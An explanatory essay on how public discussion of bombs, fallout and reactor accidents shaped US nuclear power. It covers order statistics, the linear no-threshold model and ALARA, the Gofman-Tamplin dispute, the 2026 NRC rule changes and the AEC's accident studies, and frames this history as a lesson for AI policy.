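# How early discussion of nuclear risk shaped attitudes to nuclear power, and what that history implies for AI policy

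## Nuclear power's rise and stall, and the claim that fear caused it

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat that atoms release when they split. The United States built the world's largest fleet of reactors and then almost stopped building them. Utilities ordered 217 reactors between 1966 and 1974, 13 in the next four years, and none in the quarter-century after that. A common explanation is that bombs, fallout and accidents, and what officials, scientists, campaigners and journalists said about them, frightened the public, and that this fear created political pressure for rules that made reactors too slow and too expensive to build. A rival explanation is that nuclear power became too expensive to compete, and that construction would have stalled even without public fear.

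People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) cite nuclear power because it looks like a completed test of what happens when the public is warned about a powerful technology. Some conclude that loud warnings can deprive society of something useful, while others conclude that reassurances from a technology's promoters destroy the trust it depends on.

### How a reactor works, and how it fails

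A nuclear power reactor splits atoms to produce heat, which turns water into steam to drive a turbine. In the core, a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom and splits it, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons. These split more atoms, sustaining a chain reaction. Today's US reactors are light water reactors, in which ordinary water flows through the core, slows the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and carries away the heat. To shut the reactor down, operators insert rods that absorb neutrons.

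After a reactor shuts down and the chain reaction ends, the fuel keeps heating up because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power and is still about half a percent a day later. In a large reactor, half a percent is about 15 megawatts, so water has to keep flowing for days. If it stops, the fuel can overheat and melt, an accident known as a core melt. Emergency pumps are meant to prevent this, and if they fail, the containment, a thick shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, is meant to hold in whatever the fuel releases.

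Walker, the US regulator's historian, recounts in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946* (2000) that experts had long thought a core melt unlikely but possible. Three accidents dominate the later history. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, operators who had turned off safety systems for a test lost control of a reactor that had no containment building. The explosion and fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. Three cores melted, and the authorities evacuated areas as far as 30 miles away.

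The harm such a release does to people depends on the dose, which is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of body tissue, weighted for how harmful that kind of radiation is and how sensitive the tissue is. Dose is measured in sieverts, though older American documents use the rem, a hundredth of a sievert. Natural sources such as rock, radon gas and cosmic rays give most people two or three thousandths of a sievert a year. Several sieverts at once can kill within weeks. At low doses, the expected harm is a slightly higher chance of cancer years later, usually too slight to detect among the cancers that would have occurred anyway. Regulators therefore estimate it with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. From 1961, the US limit for a member of the public near a nuclear plant was 0.5 rem a year,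 about twice the dose from natural sources.

### The boom and the end of orders

The American nuclear industry began as a government project. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body, and gave it a virtual monopoly of the technology. A 1954 law let private companies in and left the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker judges these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", and thinks the AEC gradually lost public confidence because it gave priority to weapons and promotion. He also finds that officials were in a hurry in 1954 because they feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain and wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses, and that any shortage of electricity played little part.

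Utilities were interested but wary, since everyone expected early nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants. In 1963 General Electric offered, at a loss, to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. This was a "turnkey" contract, meaning that the company would hand over a plant ready to operate. Westinghouse made turnkey offers too, and the two firms lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. But the contracts persuaded utilities that nuclear power could compete, and worries about air pollution from coal helped. Utilities ordered many plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, even though the industry had no experience operating plants larger than about 200.

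The AEC licensed each plant in two steps. It issued a construction permit once it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and an operating licence when the finished plant met its requirements. Building could therefore start while some safety questions were still open. The boom itself caused some of the delay that the industry complained of. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's reviewers saw their caseload grow by about 600 percent while their number grew by about 50 percent, and the average wait for a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months.

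The yearly counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* add up as follows.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| 1985–2003 | 0 | 11 | 104 |

Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, fell to 4 in 1975, and ended with 2 in 1978. Utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors up to 2003 and cancelled 124 of them. Other sources give slightly different yearly figures, but the sequence is not in doubt, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have started the industry's decline. Buyers had already cancelled 53 reactors by the end of 1978. Lanouette (1985), a journalist who covered atomic energy, wrote that the programme "had stalled well before" the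 accident. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), historians at the Department of Energy, wrote in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that a de facto national moratorium on buying reactors already existed when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. The accident may still have contributed to the 60 cancellations in the six years after 1978.

The word "decline" can also mislead. Orders collapsed and utilities never built many of the reactors they had planned, but plants already under construction kept opening, and the number of operable reactors did not peak until 1990, at 112. Nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 12.5 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 1990, and has stayed near 20 percent since.

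Congress broke up the AEC in the middle of the collapse. Critics had complained for years that one agency could not both promote and regulate a technology, and by 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two duties should be separate. The energy crisis also led President Nixon to want a new agency that might license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975.

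No company started building a new US reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to *Nuclear Power in the USA*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget. The US now has 94 of the world's 439 reactors, and another 80 are under construction worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Other countries have taken different paths. France gets 67 percent of its electricity from 57 reactors. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Japan shut all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and has since restarted 15.

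American interest in nuclear power has recently revived. The Department of Commerce has outlined a $120 billion framework agreement for eight large reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit in nearly six decades for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which is cooled by gas instead of water, as Patel reported in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (2026). The permit raised hopes of a comeback, but costs remain high and some projects are in trouble, as Young noted in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (2026).

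### How many people nuclear power has killed

The usual yardstick is deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 80,000 Americans use in a year. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research website, has combined published estimates that count both accidents and air pollution:

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
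| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The differences between the bottom three are too small to mean much. Coal and gas are far higher because their smoke and fumes kill people every year in ordinary operation.

The nuclear figure depends on how one counts deaths from Chernobyl. Ritchie includes about 430 from that accident and about 2,300 from Fukushima, nearly all of the latter caused by the strain of evacuation, not radiation. About 30 workers and firefighters died at Chernobyl within months, two of them on the night of the explosion. Estimates of later deaths are mostly projections. The World Health Organization and other UN bodies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. A team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. A report for Green members of the European Parliament estimated 30,000 to 60,000.

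Much of the gap comes from how far each estimate applies LNT. If every small dose carries a proportionally small risk, then tiny doses to hundreds of millions of people add up to thousands of deaths that no survey could detect. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to make such projections because it considers the effects of these doses too uncertain. Counting 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors had generated a little under 100,000 terawatt-hours when Ritchie made her estimate. That is well above the rates for wind and solar, but less than a quarter of the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal.

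Nobody had this record in 1965 or 1975, when Americans were forming opinions about plants much larger than any that had been running for long. It shows that nuclear power turned out far safer than coal, but the early warnings may still have been reasonable when they were made.

### The claim in five links

To say that fear stalled nuclear power is to claim that one thing led to another, in this order:

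1. **Discussion.** Officials, scientists, companies, campaigners and the press talk publicly about the dangers of bombs, fallout and reactor accidents.
2. **Attitudes.** Their audience comes to fear reactors, or to distrust the people in charge of them.
3. **Political action.** Fear and distrust become protests, lawsuits, referendums and votes, and politicians respond.
4. **Rules and delay.** Regulators, courts and legislatures demand more of each plant, so plants take longer and cost more.
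5. **Fewer reactors.** Utilities cancel orders and place no new ones.

People inside the industry have believed something like this. Alvin Weinberg, one of its founding physicists, wrote in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly". *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (National Academies, 2023), which quotes him, ranks public opposition among the most salient obstacles to new plants. It also describes how opposition can do harm without the fourth link, because a technology with a reputation for controversy has trouble raising money whatever the rules require. In a few places, every link in the chain seems to have held. The first widespread objections to proposed plants followed the public quarrel over fallout from weapons tests. In 1963 and 1964, in Walker's account, protests played a vital role in ending plans for reactors in New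 York City and at Bodega Bay in California.

Two cancelled plants are far fewer than 124, though, and the national timing fits the claim poorly. Walker writes that by the summer of 1971, distrust of the AEC was growing and support for nuclear power was falling. Yet utilities ordered 80 reactors in 1972 and 1973, more than in any other two-year period. If fear did the damage, it did so slowly, by making plants harder to finish rather than by deterring utilities from ordering them. The collapse came after the oil embargo of October 1973, during years of high inflation and weakening demand for electricity.

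Those conditions are central to the rival account, in which economics stalled the industry. Holl and colleagues point out that weak demand led utilities to cancel and delay coal plants too. In the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), Thomas Wellock, another NRC historian, describes how campaigns aimed at state and local officials helped to scrap many planned reactors, but he also says that most plants that fail do so for economic reasons. The two accounts overlap at the fourth link. Holl and colleagues say that safety and environmental concerns helped drive up costs, so a utility that cancelled a reactor because it had become too expensive may have been responding indirectly to public fear. How much fear is to blame therefore depends largely on how much of the rise in cost came from rules, and how many of those rules regulators would have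 written without that fear.

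## How fear of bombs and fallout passed to reactors

The historian Spencer Weart wrote one of the fullest accounts of where the fear of reactors came from. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and its revised version, *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), he traced images of atomic energy through newspapers, films, novels and advertisements. He concluded that the public's fear of reactors grew out of earlier fears, above all of the hydrogen bomb.

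### From radium to the test ban

Weart starts with radium, which became a worldwide sensation around 1900. People had long believed that rays, from sunlight to the evil eye, could heal or harm, and they attached these ideas to the new element. Radium and uranium turn into other elements as they decay, so physicists were happy to call themselves the new alchemists. Enthusiasts called radium an "elixir of life", and doctors used it to treat some skin cancers. Novelists imagined death rays and a terrorist with an atomic bomb, and H. G. Wells imagined an atomic war followed by an atomic-powered utopia. Weart told the writer Pethokoukis in *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart on the history of nuclear energy* that attitudes before 1945 were mostly positive, but the frightening images were already circulating.

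Hiroshima made real the atomic destruction that pulp fiction had imagined, but it did not turn the public against atomic energy in general, partly because governments worked hard to prevent that. American, British, French and Soviet leaders all worried about how frightened their people were, and they promoted reactors, nuclear ships and irradiated seeds as "Atoms for Peace". For almost a decade, people felt both hope and fear about atomic energy.

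The balance shifted in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Its fallout, the radioactive dust thrown up by the explosion, sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. People in Japan began to worry about radioactive tuna. The historian Gordin (2012), reviewing Weart's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, calls fallout the central node in Weart's web of nuclear fear. Fallout is invisible and poisonous, can turn up anywhere, and can't be fought off.

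A protest movement began in Japan and spread around the world. According to Weart, its members mainly feared being bombed, but its leaders chose to campaign against testing because stopping the tests might slow the arms race and because fallout was a "backyard issue" that reached people who would never see a bomb. Campaigners could say that fallout was in mothers' milk and children's teeth. The AEC helped them by keeping quiet about the harm from its tests in Nevada. Weart told a National Academies workshop that this secretive, "Father knows best" manner backfired.

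Thousands of miles from a nuclear test, fallout gave each person only a tiny dose of radiation. To say that fallout was killing people, campaigners had to assume that very small doses, spread over very many people, add up to deaths. Weart thinks that scientists who felt guilty about atomic weapons settled on this assumption although the evidence was inconclusive.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The arms race went on, but the three countries' tests no longer spread fallout around the world, and the movement against testing collapsed.

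### What moved to reactors, and why

Weart claims that many of the people and organisations that had fought bomb tests went on to fight reactors, using much the same arguments about low-level radiation. He also claims that fear of reactors is partly a "displaced" fear of war. In his account, people could not bear to think about nuclear war, so they stopped thinking about it and became afraid of reactors instead.

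Historical records largely support the claim about activists. At Bodega Bay in May 1963, opponents of the planned reactor released some 1,500 balloons. In attached notes, they asked finders to imagine each balloon as a particle of strontium-90 or iodine-131, both notorious from fallout. In St Louis, a citizens' committee that had collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90 later widened its work to pollution in general, including from reactors. The physicist Ernest Sternglass blamed infant deaths first on fallout and then on nuclear plants. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, Olds's thesis on three decades of American anti-nuclear rhetoric, likewise describes arguments that developed from one period to the next. Weart's own example of the German Greens is weaker. He describes them as an anti-bomb party that converted to opposing reactors, but protesters had occupied a reactor site at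 Wyhl in 1975, five years before the party existed.

Displacement is much harder to test, because nobody can observe it directly. But it implies that fear of reactors should fall when fear of war falls, and Weart found this pattern. Crease reports in *Nuclear fear revisited* that polls, surveys and media analyses led Weart to conclude that nuclear fear declined after 1986, the year Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and the Cold War began to ease. Chernobyl happened that same year, and Weart partly attributes the decline to the accident. It put an end to the industry's grander promises, encouraged more cautious technology and reduced the number of new reactors, which left the anti-nuclear movement with less to oppose. The decline is therefore consistent with displacement, but it could also have happened because the public had fewer new reactors to worry about.

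The decline also fits a simpler psychological explanation, that people associated reactors with bombs and worried about both at once. Displacement makes the stronger claim that people avoided thinking about war and fixed on reactors instead. The timing at Bodega Bay does not fit that claim well, because the balloons went up three months before the test ban, when people still worried openly and intensely about bombs. The growth of protest in the later 1960s also has an obvious alternative explanation, since utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers then.

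Gordin objects that Weart treats the link between bombs and reactors as almost purely symbolic. Reactors make plutonium for warheads, the same mines supply uranium for both, and early naval reactors powered submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the United States a single agency built the weapons and promoted the power plants. A person who distrusted reactors because of bombs may have had good reason. Weart openly supports nuclear power and spends much of the second half of his book arguing that fear of it is irrational, so his psychological explanation deserves some caution.

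Fear of fallout could also have passed to reactors through simple reasoning, without symbols or displacement. If a tiny dose of radiation can cause cancer, it can do so whether it comes from a bomb or a power plant. Anyone the fallout campaign had persuaded that tiny doses can cause cancer therefore had a reason to object to reactors. Whether it was a good reason depends on whether the linear no-threshold model is correct.

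### The linear no-threshold model

As a formula, LNT is

extra risk of fatal cancer = *a* × dose

The constant *a* is the risk factor. Its usual present-day value is about 5 percent per sievert, or 0.05 percent per rem. On this model a person who receives 1 rem, or 10 thousandths of a sievert (10 millisieverts), has an extra 1-in-2,000 chance of dying of cancer. For a whole population, the expected number of deaths is

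deaths = *a* × number of people × average dose

The last two terms together make the collective dose, in person-rem. The predicted number of deaths depends only on this total, an assumption the fallout campaign needed. The model predicts one death whether 2,000 people receive 1 rem each or 2 million people receive a thousandth of a rem each.

Other models match LNT at high doses but differ at low doses. In a threshold model, risk is zero up to some dose and rises above it. Proponents of hormesis think small doses are good for people. Many scientists accept a straight line but make it less steep at low doses, because cells have more chance to repair slow or slight damage. The usual 5 percent figure already includes such a reduction, by a factor of two.

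The best evidence comes from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their risk of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) is proportional to dose down to about 100 millisieverts, according to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most regulators follow. Below that level, any effect is too small to detect against the ordinary cancer rate.

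The cancer deaths that LNT predicts from low doses are hard to detect. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers. If 10,000 Americans each received 10 millisieverts, LNT would predict 5 extra deaths on top of roughly 2,000, while chance alone would commonly move the total by 40 in either direction. A study would need about 2.6 million such people for the predicted excess to reach twice the chance variation, and four times as many if the dose were halved. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the exposed and unexposed groups could hide the effect or imitate it.

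Larger studies have found evidence of harm at lower doses. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, David Richardson and colleagues found that deaths from solid cancer rose with dose even among those who had received less than 100 millisieverts. According to a 2020 review cited by the NRC, a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 millisieverts. A human study has almost no chance of showing whether doses as small as a year's natural radiation cause cancer.

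### How the model became a rule

Weart's suggestion that anti-bomb scientists chose the no-threshold model is at best a partial explanation of its adoption. The scientific idea predated the dispute over fallout. From the late 1920s onward, experiments with fruit flies had shown that mutations increase in proportion to X-ray dose, with no visible threshold. The dispute made the question urgent, and at its height in 1956 a committee of American geneticists applied the same reasoning to human heredity.

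In 1959 the ICRP recommended that doses be kept "as low as practicable", a phrase it later changed to "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Under this rule, a plant must not only keep doses within the legal limit but also make every reasonable effort to reduce them further. The rule is based on LNT, under which every dose carries some risk and so every reduction has some benefit.

In 1991 the NRC rewrote its radiation standards and based them explicitly on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. It set the limit for workers at 5 rem a year, so that their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in other industries. The commissioners conceded that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. They adopted the model as a matter of policy because they had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

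Critics make two separate complaints about the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The first is that it is wrong. Weart points out that life evolved amid natural radiation, and that people who live in brick houses or in naturally radioactive parts of China do not seem to be harmed by it. In 2015 three petitioners asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abandon the model and raise the public's dose limit to 10 rem a year, arguing partly that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

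The other complaint is that ALARA has no stopping point, so plants spend large sums to avoid trivial doses. This could be true even if LNT were exactly right. If the risk of death is 5 percent per sievert, avoiding one person-rem prevents one two-thousandth of a death. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent a death, avoiding that person-rem is worth $5,000, and a plant that spends $50,000 on it is wasting money. The NRC reports that the amounts companies are willing to spend vary widely and are generally well above the value it recommends. In 2021 it argued that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose, but it now says that in practice plant operators have come to feel they must use any available means of reducing dose.

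Defenders reply that a cautious assumption is right when the evidence cannot settle the matter and the people exposed have not chosen the risk. They also have a biological argument. NRC staff wrote in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired their DNA perfectly at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no harm, and they thought this unlikely.

### Gofman and Tamplin's 32,000 deaths

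The argument over low radiation doses turned to reactors in earnest in 1969. John Gofman, a physician and chemist, and Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, studied the health effects of radiation at the Livermore laboratory in California with AEC funding. Their quarrel with the agency began over fallout. Sternglass had claimed that bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin checked the claim and concluded that the figure was closer to 4,000. AEC officials welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but urged Tamplin to publish it without his own estimate, and he refused.

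Gofman and Tamplin then turned to the doses that the government permitted from peaceful uses of the atom. Officials could not check everyone's dose against the individual limit of 0.5 rem a year, so they set a guide for the population average at a third of that limit, or 0.17 rem. By 1970 Gofman and Tamplin estimated that if the whole country received this average dose every year, it would cause about 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year, equal to roughly a tenth of US cancer deaths at the time. They called for a tenfold cut in the permitted dose.

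The size of the estimate is easy to check. The United States had about 200 million people, so the collective dose would be

200 million people × 0.17 rem = 34 million person-rem a year

Gofman and Tamplin's estimate of 32,000 deaths from 34 million person-rem works out to one death for about every 1,060 person-rem, or a risk factor of about 9.4 percent per sievert. Today's factor of 5 percent per sievert (0.0005 per rem) gives 17,000 deaths. Their estimate was about twice what a regulator would calculate today from the same dose, which is not a large disagreement in this field.

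In 1972, a National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the evidence estimated the average American's actual dose from nuclear power at about 0.003 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year, less than one 50,000th of the guide. The committee thought that even a much larger industry could keep the average below 1 millirem.

| Average dose a year to 200 million people | Collective dose (person-rem) | Deaths a year, Gofman and Tamplin's factor | Deaths a year, 5% per sievert |
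|---|---|---|---|
| 170 millirem (the official guide) | 34,000,000 | 32,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 millirem (ceiling for a larger industry) | 200,000 | about 190 | 100 |
| 0.003 millirem (reactors in 1970) | 600 | about 0.6 | 0.3 |

At the doses reactors actually delivered in routine operation, Gofman and Tamplin's own risk factor predicts about one death every two years in the whole country. Natural radiation of 250 millirem a year would cause about 25,000 deaths a year, calculated by the same method with the present-day risk factor.

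Each side could fairly accuse the other of misleading the public. The figure of 32,000 deaths a year assumed that every American received the full permitted dose of 170 millirem, and a listener who missed that condition would think that nuclear plants were about to kill that many people. The AEC was right that no plausible number of normally operating reactors could have given everyone that dose. But it also defended the guide as safe, and by the government's own cautious assumption about low doses, exposure at the full permitted level was not safe. If reactors would never come near the guide, lowering it would have cost the industry little, and refusing to lower it invited suspicion.

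The 1972 committee partly agreed with each side. It estimated that 170 millirem a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually, most likely about 6,000, well below Gofman and Tamplin's figure. But it also called the guide "unnecessarily high", because society's needs could be met with far lower doses. The AEC had already proposed in 1971 that new reactors be designed to give a person at the plant boundary no more than about 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the individual limit.

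This arithmetic excludes accidents, which worried many opponents more than routine emissions. But it shows that a warning can be based on a defensible calculation and still give people a badly wrong idea of the danger they face.

### The rules under revision

President Trump reopened the dispute on 23 May 2025 by signing Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The American Institute of Physics reported that the order criticised the existing approach as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order instructed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which a plant would not have to reduce exposure further.

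The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, largely declined to follow the president on the science. The agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold and no suitable alternative to the linear model, and it concluded that the evidence does not currently support determinate limits for cancer. It still proposed to drop ALARA and replace it with a "graded approach", in which set dose levels below the legal limits trigger specified protective measures. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). The basic limits would stay the same, but workers could exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year cap, and companies could apply for higher public limits case by case.

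In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the change would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of it went to the country's 94 reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is very little for a plant that costs billions. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and Nieh expects the change to matter more to companies designing new, smaller reactors than to existing plants. Still, such small savings are hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA, as a rule about radiation doses, is a main reason nuclear power is expensive, though other safety rules may be.

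Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, points out that under the NRC's proposal, people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind LNT while weakening the protections based on it. Former Environmental Protection Agency staff called the changes "deeply flawed" in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), and want the NRC to start again or abandon the proposal. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA from the rules for its own reactors. The NRC stopped taking comments on 31 August and scheduled its final rule for 17 February 2027, according to the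 Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). That is almost three months after the president's deadline.

The broadest criticism came in November 2025, before the NRC had published anything. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argued that the order dismissed an international scientific consensus on LNT and offered no tested replacement. They also argued that the White House was undermining the NRC's independence. An earlier order had the president's budget office supervise the agency's rulemaking, and the new one directed the agency to consult the Departments of Energy and Defense about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want reactors built quickly. Guerra and Khlaaf thought the government was using a supposed AI arms race as a pretext. AI companies were asking for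 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

The NRC keeps the linear model and rejects a threshold in its proposal, which weakens the first of these objections. The worry about independence is harder to dismiss. In 2021 the NRC considered much the same complaints about ALARA and kept the rule. In 2026 it proposed to abolish the rule after a president told it to reconsider, although its view of the science was almost unchanged. The agency attributes the change to regulatory experience, but it also lists global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the reasons for urgency. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that if haste leads to poor safety, the public could develop a lasting distrust of nuclear technology.

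## What officials said about accidents, and how they lost credibility

Gofman and Tamplin's dispute with the AEC was over what reactors release in normal operation. Accidents were harder for officials to discuss, because for most of the AEC's existence nobody could calculate how likely a serious one was. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, told a National Academies workshop that officials and the industry had tried three ways to win the public's trust. They asked people to trust the experts until about 1970, and then to trust the numbers during the 1970s. Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they have tried to earn trust by running plants well.

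### Trust the experts

In the first period, the AEC and the industry ran publicity campaigns explaining that reactor designs would prevent most accidents and contain the rest. The law did not require public hearings on new reactors, and the AEC rarely held them. Then the AEC approved Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor near Detroit, despite criticism of its design. After the approval caused an outcry, more of the licensing process took place in public. The industry welcomed the hearings, expecting that more information could only reassure people.

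The most damaging information came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) itself. In 1957 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, was considering a law on insurance for nuclear plants and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Scientists at the government's Brookhaven laboratory answered in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). They imagined that a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for about 170 megawatts of electricity, lost its cooling water, and that the emergency cooling and the containment then both failed. They estimated that in the worst case the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion in damage.

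The Brookhaven scientists had no way to calculate how likely this was. The AEC polled experts and reported that the probability was "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor per year (Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, 2021). It also admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would imply that one could exist, according to an official NRC history (Bartel, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, 2016).

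The study supported the case for the insurance law, the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. In July, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) told Congress that private insurers were offering at most $60 million of cover per plant. The Act added $500 million from the government and capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst-case damage. Ford (2022), in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*, points out that the industry refused to build plants in large numbers until it had this protection. Insurers and utilities may have held back because nobody could measure the risk, even if it was small. But the AEC's July report also called an accident a "remote possibility", and people who heard this could fairly ask why the industry would not bear the cost of one. Time magazine later judged that WASH-740 had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any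 other argument. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC in the 1970s, called it an "albatross around our necks".

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update to WASH-740. One member expected new containment buildings and safety systems to lower the damage estimate. Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, had already warned that applying the same method to larger reactors might raise it, and he was right. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the 1965 draft put the worst case at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The disaster could cover an area as large as Pennsylvania.

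To put these figures in proportion, the AEC looked for an estimate of how likely a major accident was, and it obtained two. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, had so little operating data that it could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that limit, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two such accidents a year. A second estimate, based on a mixture of judgement and failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Even at the high end of that range, the same country would average one accident every 100,000 years. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

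The AEC told the Joint Committee that the estimated consequences had grown, but it did not publish the update. It refused to release the draft to anti-nuclear groups or to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, and promised Gravel a new study instead. It released the draft in 1973, after Myron Cherry, a lawyer for the groups, threatened to sue. Opponents could then say that an accident might kill 45,000 people and that the government had withheld the estimate from the public for eight years.

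Meanwhile the experts had lost their main reason for confidence, which was that containment buildings would hold in whatever a damaged core released. In 1966, while reviewing large new reactors in Illinois and New York, the AEC's safety advisers realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. They named this the China syndrome, after a joke that the fuel would melt through the earth to China. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, later wrote that until then the experts had counted the consequence of even the worst accident as zero. After 1966 they had to argue that a disaster was possible but very improbable.

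The AEC chose to rely on the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and pipes that flood the core if normal cooling fails. A task force advised making it so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design rules required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The agency moved money from research on molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. Its senior safety advisers drafted a letter warning that, without better emergency cooling, future reactors would be suitable only for remote sites. The commissioners stopped them from sending it, according to Ford's review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?* (2021).

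Tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971 then suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed. In a small mock-up of a reactor, steam pressure kept most of the emergency water from reaching the core. The AEC opened hearings on performance standards in January 1972. The agency's opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists, which Ford himself ran from that year. They accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. In Wellock's account, the AEC came across as a zealous promoter with little commitment to safety, and even members of the Joint Committee began to talk about breaking it up.

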